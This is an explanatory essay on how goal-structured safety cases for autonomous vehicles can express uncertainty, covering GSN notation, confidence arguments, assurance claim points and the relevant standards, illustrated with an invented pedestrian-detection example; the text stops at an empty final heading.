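# Expressing Uncertainty in Goal-Structured Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems

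## What a goal-structured safety case says and leaves unsaid

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railway signalling, offshore platforms, military aircraft and, increasingly, self-driving vehicles. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. Many authors draw the argument as a graph in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where boxes hold claims and arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it. The graph makes the argument easier to follow and dispute, but its core symbols do not show how strongly anyone should believe each step.

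### Who writes a safety case and who judges it

The organisation that builds or runs a system usually writes the safety case, and a regulator, customer or independent assessor judges it. In Australia, for example, the operator of an offshore oil or gas facility submits the case to the national regulator, and may not build, run, modify or decommission the facility without a case in force for that stage, according to a survey of industries in *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021). The guidance comes from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network whose working group on assurance cases also maintains the GSN standard. A case should inform decisions for as long as the system exists, including whether to accept the basic design, deploy the system or collect more evidence, and when to retire it, so its authors must keep it up to date.

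On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, and these rules take a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

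Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the two parallel draft texts, explains who reviews the manufacturer's safety case under each. The first text binds the countries that apply it, likely including the EU, Japan and South Korea, and a government approval authority reviews the case. The second is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada may or may not turn into domestic rules. Under it, a designated assessor reviews the case. In March 2026 Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports on the website GlobalAutoRegs. An assessor with few pass/fail criteria to check has to decide whether an argument is good enough, so it matters a good deal whether the argument's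 weak points are visible.

### Where the practice and the notation came from

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the explicit practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and its conceptual basis to the 1990s. Two British groups did most of the early work: Tim Kelly and John McDermid at the University of York, and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at the consultancy Adelard. Both drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who had studied how people support claims in ordinary argument, outside formal logic. York produced GSN in the early 1990s, and Adelard produced a rival notation, Claims Arguments Evidence.

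Presenting the argument as a graph was partly meant to save reviewers work. Reviewers of long prose safety cases often had to search for the argument before they could criticise it, a task that SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) calls "industrial archaeology".

Whether safety cases make systems safer is much less certain. Habli and his co-authors, all from York and sympathetic to the method, found very little systematic research on the question. The main study they discuss relied on a literature review and on interviews in which practitioners reported their own experience. They also treat some criticisms as credible, including the risk of confirmation bias, since people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. These are reasons not to trust a safety case merely because it is well drawn, but they don't prove that safety cases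 fail. Most safety activities lack good evidence that they work, because their effects are hard to measure.

### The symbols and the two relations

Core GSN has six symbols.

| Symbol | Shape | What the author puts in it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a full sentence |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that connects a goal to its subgoals |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
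| Context | Rounded box | A definition or document that fixes the scope of a claim or strategy |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for stating a claim or choosing a strategy |

Authors can also put a hollow diamond under a goal or strategy to show that they have not yet developed that line of argument.

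Two kinds of arrow connect the symbols. A "supported by" arrow has a solid head and runs from a goal to a subgoal, strategy or solution, or from a strategy to a subgoal. An "in context of" arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. The arrows cannot form loops, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly. A context or assumption applies to the whole argument below the element it is attached to, while a justification applies only to that element.

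Under the standard, an author who draws "supported by" arrows from a goal to two subgoals asserts that the truth of both is *sufficient* to establish the goal. Likewise, an author who draws an arrow from a goal to a solution asserts that the evidence is sufficient to establish the claim. Yet the same standard's advice to reviewers describes assurance arguments as generally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable without proving it. The two statements are compatible, since an author may assert sufficiency and a reviewer may doubt it, but the arrow records only the author's assertion.

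### A pedestrian-detection example

The following safety-case fragment is an invented example that covers one part of an automated vehicle's safety, pedestrian detection. The "operating domain" is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, other traffic) in which the vehicle has to work.

- G1 (goal): The vehicle detects pedestrians well enough to avoid harming them in its operating domain.
  - A1 (assumption, attached to G1): The test data represent the operating domain.
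  - G2 (subgoal of G1): The vehicle detects pedestrians at the required rate in recorded road data.
    - Sn1 (solution): Report of tests on recorded road data.
  - G3 (subgoal of G1): The vehicle detects pedestrians at the required rate in simulated rare situations.
    - Sn2 (solution): Report of simulation tests.

"Supported by" arrows run from G1 to G2 and G3, from G2 to Sn1, and from G3 to Sn2. An "in context of" arrow runs from G1 to A1. A fuller version would add a context symbol referring to the definition of the operating domain, and perhaps a strategy such as "argument by type of test", both omitted here to keep the fragment small.

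### Four places where doubt can sit

A sceptical reader can attack this graph at its evidence, its inference, its context or assumptions, and the completeness of its subclaims.

The first source of uncertainty is the evidence. Sn1 only points to a report, which may be wrong. If the people who labelled the road recordings overlooked some pedestrians in dark clothing, the test would not count the detector's failures on those pedestrians, and the reported detection rate would be too high. Sn2 relies on a simulator, whose images of a wet road at night may differ from what a real camera records. The UN rules require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet credibility criteria. Even a reliable report may not support the claim. If Sn1 describes careful tests of last year's software, the result may not hold for the version on the road. SCSC's guidance therefore treats a document's reliability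 separately from its adequacy for the particular claim.

Even if both reports are sound, so that G2 and G3 are true, the inference from them to G1 is open to doubt. The subgoals concern detection rates, while G1 concerns avoiding harm, and a vehicle may detect nearly every pedestrian but some of them too late to brake. The subgoals may also be less independent than they look. If engineers built the simulated situations from the same road recordings, any kind of pedestrian missing from the recordings will probably be missing from the simulations too, and G3 will add less to G2 than it appears to in the graph.

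A1 is different because the author openly leaves it unsupported. If the recordings come from dry summer days and the operating domain includes winter evenings, G2 and G3 remain true of their own data but provide little evidence about the streets where the vehicle will drive. Because A1 is attached to G1, its failure weakens everything beneath G1.

The last kind of doubt is whether a subgoal is missing. Neither subgoal deals with a camera half covered in mud, so G1 may need a third about detection with degraded sensors. SCSC's guidance recognises only three kinds of assertion in an argument (inference, context and solution), and under that scheme a missing subgoal is one way an inference can be insufficient. It is still worth treating separately, because a reviewer can point to the evidence, arrows and assumptions on the page, but a missing subgoal has no symbol. To notice the gap, a reviewer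 has to know enough about cameras, roads and pedestrians.

### Weak links and strong links look the same

Core GSN does not use line thickness, colour or numbers to show the strength of a link. If Sn1 reported on a single afternoon's drive instead of two years of driving in every season with two independent teams checking the labels, the diagram would have the same circle and arrow, and quite possibly the same words in the circle. The hollow diamond shows that support is missing, and the oval marked "A" shows that the author offers none, but neither distinguishes good support from poor.

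This is not an oversight that SCSC conceals. According to its standard, GSN documents an asserted argument and does not establish that the argument is true, and it is up to readers to decide how far to believe the top claim. To help them, the standard lists properties to check at each step:

- coverage: how much of the conclusion the evidence reaches
- dependency: whether separate strands share a hidden flaw
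- definition: whether the claim is too narrow or too loose to be useful
- directness: whether the evidence concerns the product itself or only the process that made it
- relevance: whether the evidence bears on this claim and this version of the system
- robustness: how easily a small change in the evidence would upset the conclusion

A reviewer who worked through this sensible list would find most of the problems with G1 described above. But the findings end up in the reviewer's notes, so the next reader sees the same graph unless somebody revises the argument. Extensions in the 2021 version of the standard partly fix this by letting authors mark a link that has its own supporting argument (an assurance claim point) or draw a reason why part of the case might fail (a defeater).

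### Risk is not the same as confidence

The doubts above are about the argument. They are easy to confuse with the danger on the road because both can be described as the likelihood that something is wrong.

The probability of harm is a property of the vehicle in its surroundings, such as the chance that it injures a pedestrian in a year of driving. Confidence is how strongly people are justified in believing a claim. Suppose engineers have studied one vehicle for years and are nearly certain that its injury rate is slightly above the permitted level, while a few weeks of testing suggest that a new vehicle's rate is far below it. The new vehicle has a lower estimated risk, but there is less confidence in the estimate. An assessor might reasonably refuse both, asking for a safer vehicle in the first case and more evidence in the second.

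Extra testing changes what people know about a vehicle's risk, and the results may be bad, but it does not by itself make the vehicle safer. New brakes do change the risk, and may temporarily reduce confidence because some of the old test results no longer apply. For this reason, SCSC's guidance recommends separate arguments. In a "risk argument" every claim concerns the system and its hazards, while a "confidence argument" gives reasons to believe the steps of the risk argument. The separation is not total, because a lack of confidence can lead to a change in the system itself. If developers cannot gather enough evidence about a piece of software, the guidance allows them to add a hardware backup or restrict the conditions of use.

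### Variation in the world and gaps in knowledge

Uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the world, such as when a child will run out from behind a parked van or how raindrops will scatter light in a given camera frame. Epistemic uncertainty comes from our limited knowledge of the world, such as not knowing how often the detector misses people in wheelchairs. More information can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

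Suppose the detector misses each pedestrian with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the others. If testers observe $n$ pedestrians, the usual estimate of $p$ is the fraction missed, and its typical error is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 10 misses among 1,000 pedestrians, the estimate is 1%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points. With 1,000 misses among 100,000, it is still 1%, give or take about 0.03 points. The extra testing reduces the epistemic uncertainty about $p$ tenfold, but it doesn't change the roughly 1% chance that the detector will miss the next pedestrian.

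The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what one takes as fixed. Misses at night may look random to engineers who have only camera images. With a thermal sensor, they might find that nearly all the misses involve dark clothing and are therefore predictable.

In a safety case, aleatoric uncertainty mostly belongs inside the claims. G1 states only that the vehicle will detect pedestrians "well enough", and a more precise version would state a tolerable rate of misses. The four doubts about the example are all epistemic, but more data of the same sort would not resolve all of them. The error formula is valid only if the test pedestrians resemble the ones the vehicle will meet, which is roughly assumption A1. If the recordings contain only summer days, going from 1,000 pedestrians to 100,000 gives a very precise estimate of the summer miss rate but does not reduce the doubt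 about winter.

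## Where uncertainty comes from in autonomous systems

Every safety case contains some epistemic uncertainty, but the engineers of a conventional system can often keep it small. According to Rueß and Burton (2022) in *Safe AI*, they have traditionally relied on a human who can take over, behaviour predictable enough to test, a well-defined setting, and a complete specification before the system enters service. Under those conditions, the main worries were broken hardware and design faults such as software bugs, and engineers could model how a fault in one component would spread to others. An autonomous vehicle, however, can injure somebody even when every component works as designed.

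### What autonomy adds

A public road is an open environment, meaning nobody can describe it fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved a white truck against a brightly lit sky, at an unlucky height and angle relative to the car. Each condition is ordinary, and a test programme could cover them all separately but still miss the combination. Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene give more than a million combinations.

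Requirements have the same problem, because people expect more of a vehicle than they manage to write down. Safety engineers call the difference between intended and specified behaviour the "semantic gap". Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, give a hypothetical case in which a vehicle approaches a row of parked cars and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. If the specification doesn't mention hidden areas, the vehicle can meet its requirements while driving too fast to stop, even if its software is hand-written. The specification should therefore require the vehicle to respond to pedestrians it cannot yet see. If the vehicle uses machine learning, its training data must also contain labelled hidden areas. Nolte and colleagues conclude that engineers blame AI for a good deal of uncertainty that comes from the open road.

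Learned functions add their own uncertainty. Their developers specify the desired behaviour largely through examples, and the resulting neural network may have so many interacting parameters that nobody can trace an error to its cause. A slight change to an image can also change the output completely. Some researchers respond by proving "pointwise robustness", meaning that the output stays the same for all small changes to one input. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that such proofs do not support a claim that the whole system is robust. If a detector still finds the pedestrian after a few pixels of one photograph change, that is little evidence that it will find a different pedestrian in the rain.

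Finally, conditions change after release. Cities repaint junctions, people take up electric scooters, and manufacturers update software. An assumption that was true at release can later become false without any change to the diagram. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want a safety case to address whether the system will remain trustworthy as its surroundings change, as well as whether it is fit to deploy now.

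### How Burton and Herd define the problem

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, connect these doubts to particular parts of a GSN argument. They call a system complex if interactions between its parts produce some behaviour that nobody could predict from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. They define uncertainty as any shortfall from complete, deterministic knowledge of the system. Complexity leads to uncertainty because it limits what engineers can know in advance. Even the concept of a pedestrian is emergent in this sense, since no single pixel value corresponds to a person.

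They trace uncertainty to three sources:

- the environment, such as unpredictable traffic
- observations of it, which sensor noise, a limited field of view and incomplete data all degrade
- the technical system, including the learned model

Together these produce "assurance uncertainty", a lack of knowledge about whether the safety argument is complete and valid. The three sources are causes of doubt and are separate from the four places in an argument where doubt can occur.

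Burton and Herd then state what the argument has to establish. For every input $i$ that satisfies the assumptions $A$ about the operating domain and the rest of the vehicle, the output of the model $M$ should satisfy a set of guarantees $G$:

$$A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

No realistic model achieves this for every input, so they relax the condition to a probability:

$$\Pr\big(G(i,M(i)) \mid A(i)\big) \geq AC$$

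Here each input is weighted by how often it occurs in operation, and $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, for example 0.99. Nobody knows exactly how often each input occurs, so engineers estimate a failure rate $\lambda_M$ from test samples, treating every sample as equally likely, and check whether $1-\lambda_M \geq AC$. They may also have to test measurable stand-ins for the guarantee $G$, such as a detection rate, because they cannot observe $G$ directly. Burton and Herd define the assurance gap as the difference between $\lambda_M$ and the failure rate in operation.

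Some invented numbers for the pedestrian detector show how large the gap can be. Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 4% at night, and that 5% of the test pedestrians appear at night. The estimated miss rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.05 \times 4\% = 0.675\%,$$

which satisfies a criterion of 0.99. If 40% of the pedestrians in actual service appear at night, the true rate is

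$$0.60 \times 0.5\% + 0.40 \times 4\% = 1.9\%,$$

which does not. As with the summer recordings, more data of the same kind would not close the gap. Engineers who knew the real share of night-time pedestrians could reweight the results, but they would first have to realise that darkness matters.

### Levels and severity of uncertainty

Burton and Herd separate problems like these using a hierarchy borrowed from the economist Sheila Dow. The examples in the right-hand column apply it to the pedestrian detector.

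| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome, because the world varies | Whether the detector will miss the next pedestrian, given a known miss rate |
| 2 | The estimate, within the limits of the data | Whether the miss rate is 1% or 1.3% after 1,000 test pedestrians |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | Whether the recordings contain enough nights and winters |
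| 4 | The structure behind the data | Whether engineers know which features of people and streets cause misses |

They combine the levels with a severity scale that runs from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to ignorance. Uncertainty is mild when people have enough information for a precise judgement, and severe when they can make only a partial or imprecise one. A high-confidence argument has only mild uncertainty at all four levels. This standard is demanding because statistics deal well with levels 1 and 2, but the assumptions that make those statistics relevant belong to levels 3 and 4.

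### Which source affects which part of the argument

Burton and Herd's general argument for a machine-learning function has five main subclaims, each addressing particular sources of uncertainty. The table compares these subclaims with the pedestrian-detection fragment.

| What the author must argue | Source of uncertainty | What the pedestrian fragment contains |
|---|---|---|
| The safety requirements on the model are complete and sufficient | Environment and task | Nothing; "well enough" in G1 gives no miss rate or distance |
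| The training and test data are good enough | Observations | Assumption A1, for the test data only |
| The chosen design can meet the requirements | Technical system | Nothing |
| The trained model performs well enough | Technical system | G2 and G3, with their test reports |
| People and technical safeguards will deal with problems that emerge in use | Environment and observations | Nothing |

By this comparison, the fragment has evidence for one of the five subclaims. It treats the subclaim about data as an assumption and omits the other three, including any plan for what happens after release. A full safety case would contain more, but the comparison gives reviewers a list of subclaims to look for, which helps them find gaps that GSN has no symbol for.

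Burton and Herd also apply their method to a pedestrian-recognition network, assessing how far to trust the context, evidence and inference behind selected claims. The most serious problem they find is that nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian. Engineers can describe the expected inputs only in words, which leaves severe uncertainty or even ignorance at level 4. Their suggested remedies include narrowing the operating domain, collecting more observations in service, and changing the requirement so that the vehicle must detect every obstacle, human or not.

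Designers often add a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data, so that the vehicle can slow down or stop. But it is also uncertain how well the monitor works. Testers can't tell which inputs it should flag without a good description of normal inputs, and real examples of unusual inputs are rare and hard to collect. Burton and Herd recommend dedicated tests that include synthetic images, and experiments to establish whether unusual inputs cause many of the failures.

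### Why the argument needs both words and numbers

A machine-learning model is statistical, so its safety case needs failure rates. Evidence about robustness to small input changes can also be numerical. But these numbers apply to the vehicle on the road only if assumptions such as A1 are true. Burton and Herd think that during development engineers may be able to argue only qualitatively that the specification has no serious gaps, and that accident rates provide indirect evidence later. They conclude that a convincing argument must combine quantitative and qualitative reasoning.

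A worked example for stop-sign detection shows how closely the two depend on each other. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) starts from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. He combines this limit with the camera's frame rate, the expected number of signs and the vehicle's braking to require that the detector find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. He then converts this and two other requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure that blends missed signs, false alarms and position errors.

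Each conversion needs a justification in words. A 95% detection rate may be ample if missed frames are scattered at random, since the vehicle gets many looks at each sign, but if the misses cluster, a detector could average 95% while missing one sign in twenty completely. The choice of data also needs a justification that no test score could replace. Hawkins uses roughly 52,000 images from German roads for a vehicle that will drive in Britain, so he removes signs that British roads do not use and argues that the camera that took the images performs comparably to the vehicle's.

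Burton and Herd are cautious about how far the combined approach can go. They think developers may eventually build a convincing case when the environment and task are very uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or when the system is an opaque neural network but its task is simple and well defined. When the environment, task and system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing case inconceivable with the methods of 2023. They advise developers to begin with a restricted operating domain and relax the restrictions as evidence from service accumulates.

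It is hard to say which of these descriptions fits a particular driverless taxi, because Burton and Herd have no measure of environmental or task complexity and list one as future work. The paper is also theoretical, and they did not apply the method to a working vehicle or check whether two assessors would give the same claim the same severity. I would therefore trust the method more for finding weak points than for testing whether a safety case can succeed.

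### Superposed and entangled goals

Burton and Herd describe uncertainty without changing GSN's symbols. In *Uncertainty Entangled; Modelling Safety Assurance Cases for Autonomous Systems*, Mjeda and Botterweck (2020) propose new node types and borrow terms from quantum physics. Their example is Duckietown, a model town that began as a teaching project at MIT, where small robots follow lanes using a single camera.

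They first draw a lane-following argument in ordinary GSN. The top goal is that vision-based line following is correct at all times, and its subgoals concern changes in lighting, detection of road markings, and the robot's estimate of its position in the lane. Some strategies mention uncertainty, such as "argue over uncertainty of false positives", but the argument doesn't show how large it is. The argument also accepts a mean time to failure of just over 30 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with "at all times".

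The extended notation lets an author label a node as classic, superposition or entangled and give it a belief between 0 and 1. A superposition node is a goal with several possible outcomes, and the entangled nodes beneath it are those outcomes. Their beliefs must sum to 1. Authors can also record how strongly UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for considering a topic.

Mjeda and Botterweck apply this to a related goal, that the robots will not hit any ducks. One subgoal, to identify and mitigate the risks from ducks that are difficult to detect, becomes a superposition node with two entangled goals below it:

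- All mitigations are identified and are sufficient: belief 0.9.
- The response to faults and violations includes feedback to an accident log: belief 0.1.

Beliefs have to sum to 1 when exactly one of the outcomes must be true, but these two goals could both be true or both be false. Under the proposed rule, if an engineer inspected the accident log and became more confident in it, they would have to become less confident in the mitigations for no good reason.

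Ordinary probability handles the case with a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination. The following numbers are invented:

| | Log feedback works | Log feedback fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigations sufficient | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Mitigations insufficient | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The probabilities of the four combinations sum to 1, while the beliefs in the two goals are 0.90 and 0.95. More usefully, the table gives the probability that the log works when the mitigations are insufficient, which is $0.08/0.10 = 0.8$, compared with about 0.97 when they are sufficient. The proposed notation cannot represent either conditional probability. A charitable reader could take the 0.1 to mean "the mitigations are insufficient and we rely on the log", but that is an ordinary probability distribution over two outcomes.

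Mjeda and Botterweck write a state as $\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$, where $|\alpha|^2 + |\beta|^2 = 1$, and read the squared magnitudes as beliefs. This quantum formula does not help. Quantum amplitudes differ from ordinary probabilities because they can interfere and cancel each other, but the proposal does not use this property. The formula also describes a single quantum bit, so it cannot represent entanglement, which requires at least two systems. Mjeda and Botterweck hope that such notations will benefit from quantum computers, but they show no calculation that would.

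A robot's action at one moment affects what can happen at the next, and claims in a safety case often depend on each other in ways that GSN's arrows don't show. Attaching beliefs and notes about dependence to nodes could therefore be useful, but conditional probabilities express that dependence more clearly than quantum terms do.

### What the current standards require

Mjeda and Botterweck worked from a December 2019 draft of UL 4600. UL revised the standard's safety-case requirements in the second edition (2022) and added autonomous trucking to its scope in the third, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The third edition was still the most recent in June 2026.

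UL 4600 prescribes topics that a safety case must address. These prompts mainly help design teams find missing subgoals. A prompt about black ice, for example, may expose a condition that the team forgot. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case. It treats its lists as incomplete and expects teams to add whatever matters for their own vehicle and operating domain. A team that has addressed every prompt must therefore still argue that nothing important is missing.

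ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals more directly with uncertainty in learned components. Its first edition was also current in June 2026. ISO acknowledges that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk, so the document concentrates on principles for an argument specific to each project. It covers the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, the derivation of safety requirements to manage uncertainty, and periodic re-evaluation of the argument during operation.

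Hawkins lists some of the duties. Developers must justify that the detailed requirements on the AI system are adequate, analyse the data for insufficiencies that could violate those requirements, and provide evidence for confidence that the system has no unintended functions. If the system meets its requirements in only part of the input space, they must report this to the team responsible for the wider vehicle. For the pedestrian detector, that would mean telling the vehicle's designers about a high miss rate at night, so they could add a thermal sensor or restrict night driving. None of the duties Hawkins lists requires developers to quantify confidence in the argument as a whole. However, a guidance annex in ISO's August 2024 draft included examples of assurance claim points for an assumption, an inference and an item of evidence.

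ISO leaves hazard analysis to other standards and assumes that vehicle-level safety requirements already exist. Nolte and colleagues object that it requires those requirements to be traceable to the AI-specific ones but gives no specific method for doing this. In the pedestrian example, such a method would link the detection rates in G2 and G3 to avoiding harm in G1.

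## Confidence arguments attached to the safety argument

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues introduced assurance claim points, which ISO's draft annex illustrates, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011). They also proposed the split between risk and confidence arguments that SCSC's guidance later adopted. They call the risk argument the "safety argument" and require every claim in it to have a direct role in the causal chain that leads to a hazard. Test reports and other products of development may appear in the safety argument only as solutions or context.

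In the pedestrian example, "the people who labelled the test images were well trained" belongs in the confidence argument, because badly labelled test images can mislead an assessor but don't change what the vehicle does.

The proposal was a reaction to safety cases that included anything with a possible bearing on safety. A British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod military aircraft called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) attributes the lack of focus on risk that the inquiry observed partly to mixing safety and confidence arguments. But the inquiry also found that the Nimrod case had missed the key dangers, and separating the arguments would not necessarily have revealed them.

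### Assurance deficits and claim points

An assurance deficit is any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in the safety argument. For example, somebody may have corrupted the test results while copying them. Some deficits always remain, so the aim is to find them and keep them tolerable.

Hawkins and colleagues describe deficits as blind spots, because the missing evidence could be favourable or unfavourable. If nobody has tested the detector on people in wheelchairs, a reviewer can ask how likely such a test would be to reveal poor detection. A list of deficits therefore narrows the otherwise unlimited search for counter-evidence.

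An assurance claim point (ACP) marks a step that has its own confidence argument. ACPs come in three kinds, one for each kind of assertion in a GSN graph.

| Kind of claim point | What the author asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted inference | The subclaims, if true, are sufficient for the claim above them | G2 and G3 are sufficient for G1 |
| Asserted context | The context or assumption is appropriate where the author uses it | A1 is appropriate for G1 |
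| Asserted solution | The evidence is sufficient for the claim | Sn1 is sufficient for G2 |

At each claim point, the confidence argument should convince a sceptical reader that there are grounds for believing the assertion, that the author has identified the remaining deficits, and that those deficits are acceptable. To show that a deficit is acceptable, the author must establish that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, that the rest of the safety argument is not very sensitive to the deficit, or both.

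When a step in the argument cites a document, Hawkins and colleagues consider the document's trustworthiness (freedom from flaws) generally easier to argue than its appropriateness for the claim. They want the confidence argument to treat the two separately so that authors don't neglect appropriateness.

### How version 3 of the GSN standard draws the points

In the 2011 proposal, every claim point was on a link. In version 3 of the standard, SCSC allows the symbol, a solid square with a label beside it, in two positions. A square on a link leads to an argument about the relationship, such as whether a report is appropriate evidence for a goal. A square on a solution or context symbol leads to an argument about the document itself. The reader uses the label to find the confidence argument, which may be a paragraph of text, a goal in the same graph or a goal in a separate module.

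The pedestrian-detection fragment could have these four points:

- ACP1, across the arrows from G1 to G2 and G3: the two subgoals are sufficient for G1.
- ACP2, on the link from G1 to A1: the test data represent the operating domain.
- ACP3, on the link from G2 to Sn1: the road-test report is appropriate evidence for G2.
- ACP4, on the Sn1 circle: the report is trustworthy.

ACP1 spans both arrows because the standard treats the support for a goal as indivisible. For the same reason, the standard advises against putting a square on a single arrow below a strategy. An author therefore can't use a claim point to mark G3 as the weaker of the two supports for G1, and has to explain the difference in the confidence argument at ACP1.

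*A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) extends the idea with "operational claim points", which link the graph to arguments about how people run the system. For example, a claim that staff clean the vehicle's cameras every morning could have one.

### A confidence argument for the road data

The following argument uses invented facts. At ACP3 it addresses whether the road data are relevant and independent of the training data, and at ACP4 it addresses the labels.

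- ACP3: Sn1 is appropriate evidence for G2.
  - Support: The testers used the release version of the software and the vehicle's own camera.
  - Support: No street in the test recordings appears in the training data.
  - Remaining deficit: The same team chose the routes for both sets of recordings, so both may lack the same kinds of pedestrian.
- ACP4: Sn1 is trustworthy.
  - Support: Two teams labelled every image separately, and a third person settled their disagreements.
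  - Remaining deficit: Both teams may have overlooked the same people in dark clothing.

Engineers could investigate the labelling deficit by checking a sample of the images against thermal recordings. Suppose they find 10 unlabelled pedestrians for every 1,000 labelled ones, and the detector missed 8 of those 10. Such a high miss rate is plausible because people who are hard for a labeller to see are often hard for a camera system to detect. If the report gave 10 misses among 1,000 pedestrians, the corrected figure is 18 among 1,010, or about 1.8% instead of 1%. This is counter-evidence, so the author can only argue that the safety argument is not sensitive to it. That argument holds if the requirement allows 2% of pedestrians to be missed, but not if it allows only 1.5%.

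The deficit about routes is harder to dismiss. Nobody has looked for the missing kinds of pedestrian, so the author has little basis for calling counter-evidence unlikely. The simulations behind G3 may have the same gaps as the road data, so they may not make up for them. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking for shared deficits in an overall confidence argument, because they are easy to miss when examining one claim point at a time. The best remedy here is probably to have a different team choose new routes.

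### A confidence argument for assumption A1

- ACP2: The test data represent the operating domain.
  - Support: The proportions of night driving, rain and each type of road match traffic and weather records for April to October.
  - Support: The recordings include children, wheelchair users and people pushing prams.
  - Remaining deficit: There are no recordings from November to March.
  - Remaining deficit: The engineers compared only the features they had thought to list.

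The lack of winter data is a known gap, which the developers can address by recording winter drives or keeping the vehicle off the road in those months. The second deficit belongs to Burton and Herd's fourth level because it concerns features that nobody has recognised as important. G2 and G3 both depend on A1, so the author can't plausibly call the safety argument insensitive to it. The author can only show that counter-evidence is unlikely, perhaps by running a few vehicles with safety drivers and finding no unexpected clusters of misses.

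Once A1 has this support, it no longer needs to be an assumption. In a similar example, SCSC's guidance removes an assumption that the list of hazards is complete, because a confidence argument attached to the list covers it. In the pedestrian case, A1 could likewise be replaced with a context symbol that cites a description of the test data, with ACP2 kept on the link.

### Can the test data reveal the important faults?

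The invented arguments above leave out a question that Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) ask about a real pedestrian-recognition network in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*. They attach six claim points to an argument for a learned model. The claim point for test data requires evidence that the data are representative and can reveal faults that would violate the performance requirements. A data set could contain the right proportion of partly hidden pedestrians and still fail to show that the detector depends too heavily on seeing legs.

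To investigate, they trained a small image-recognition network on street photographs and looked for internal feature maps that respond to the lower body. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. In the ten feature maps they report, the lower-body region was more active than the image as a whole in 80–85% of cases before masking and 5–25% afterwards. They conclude that the network has learned to respond to particular body parts, which counting misses alone would not have revealed. They also conclude that the test data's ability to expose faults with hidden pedestrians needs to be reassessed.

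This experiment is a useful example of looking for counter-evidence. It identified a deficit, but it doesn't show how often the network misses people whose legs are hidden. In the masked image that Burton and colleagues print, the network still recognises the woman correctly, although it also mistakes a road sign for a pedestrian.

### Soundness and contextualization arguments

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) includes the split between risk and confidence arguments in a general safety case structure for automated vehicles. The structure also has separate arguments for conformance with standards and compliance with law, and two other additions. The team, from a German university, a truck manufacturer and a testing company, based the structure on published work and on their own experience of writing and assessing safety cases.

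The first addition, a "contextualization argument", gives outside assessors the background the developers already have. It explains the company's terminology, describes the vehicle and its operating domain, and relates the everyday word "safe" to the technical claim that no unreasonable risk exists. For the pedestrian detector, it might explain what counts as a pedestrian and what counts as a detection. An assessor who misunderstood either term could accept or reject G2 for the wrong reason.

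The other argument, a "soundness argument", covers every method the developers used to deal with uncertainty in the safety case. If it includes the overall confidence argument, it should also explain why some steps have claim points and others don't, and how the claim points together provide enough confidence. It can also describe independent reviews, searches for defeaters (stated reasons why a step might fail) and numerical methods. In the pedestrian case, it would have to explain why Sn2, the simulation report, has no claim point of its own.

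Loba and colleagues call an argument sound if domain experts judge that its authors have sufficiently reduced the remaining uncertainty, whereas logicians call an argument sound if it is valid and its premises are true. They don't describe the contents of a soundness argument in detail because they consider its methods the same for any technology. They also leave open how to represent uncertainty in evidence, so an author who follows their structure must explain the doubt about the labels but has to decide whether to express it as a sentence, a grade or a probability. They plan further work on numerical methods for estimating such uncertainties and carrying them up through the argument.

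### What the method does not decide

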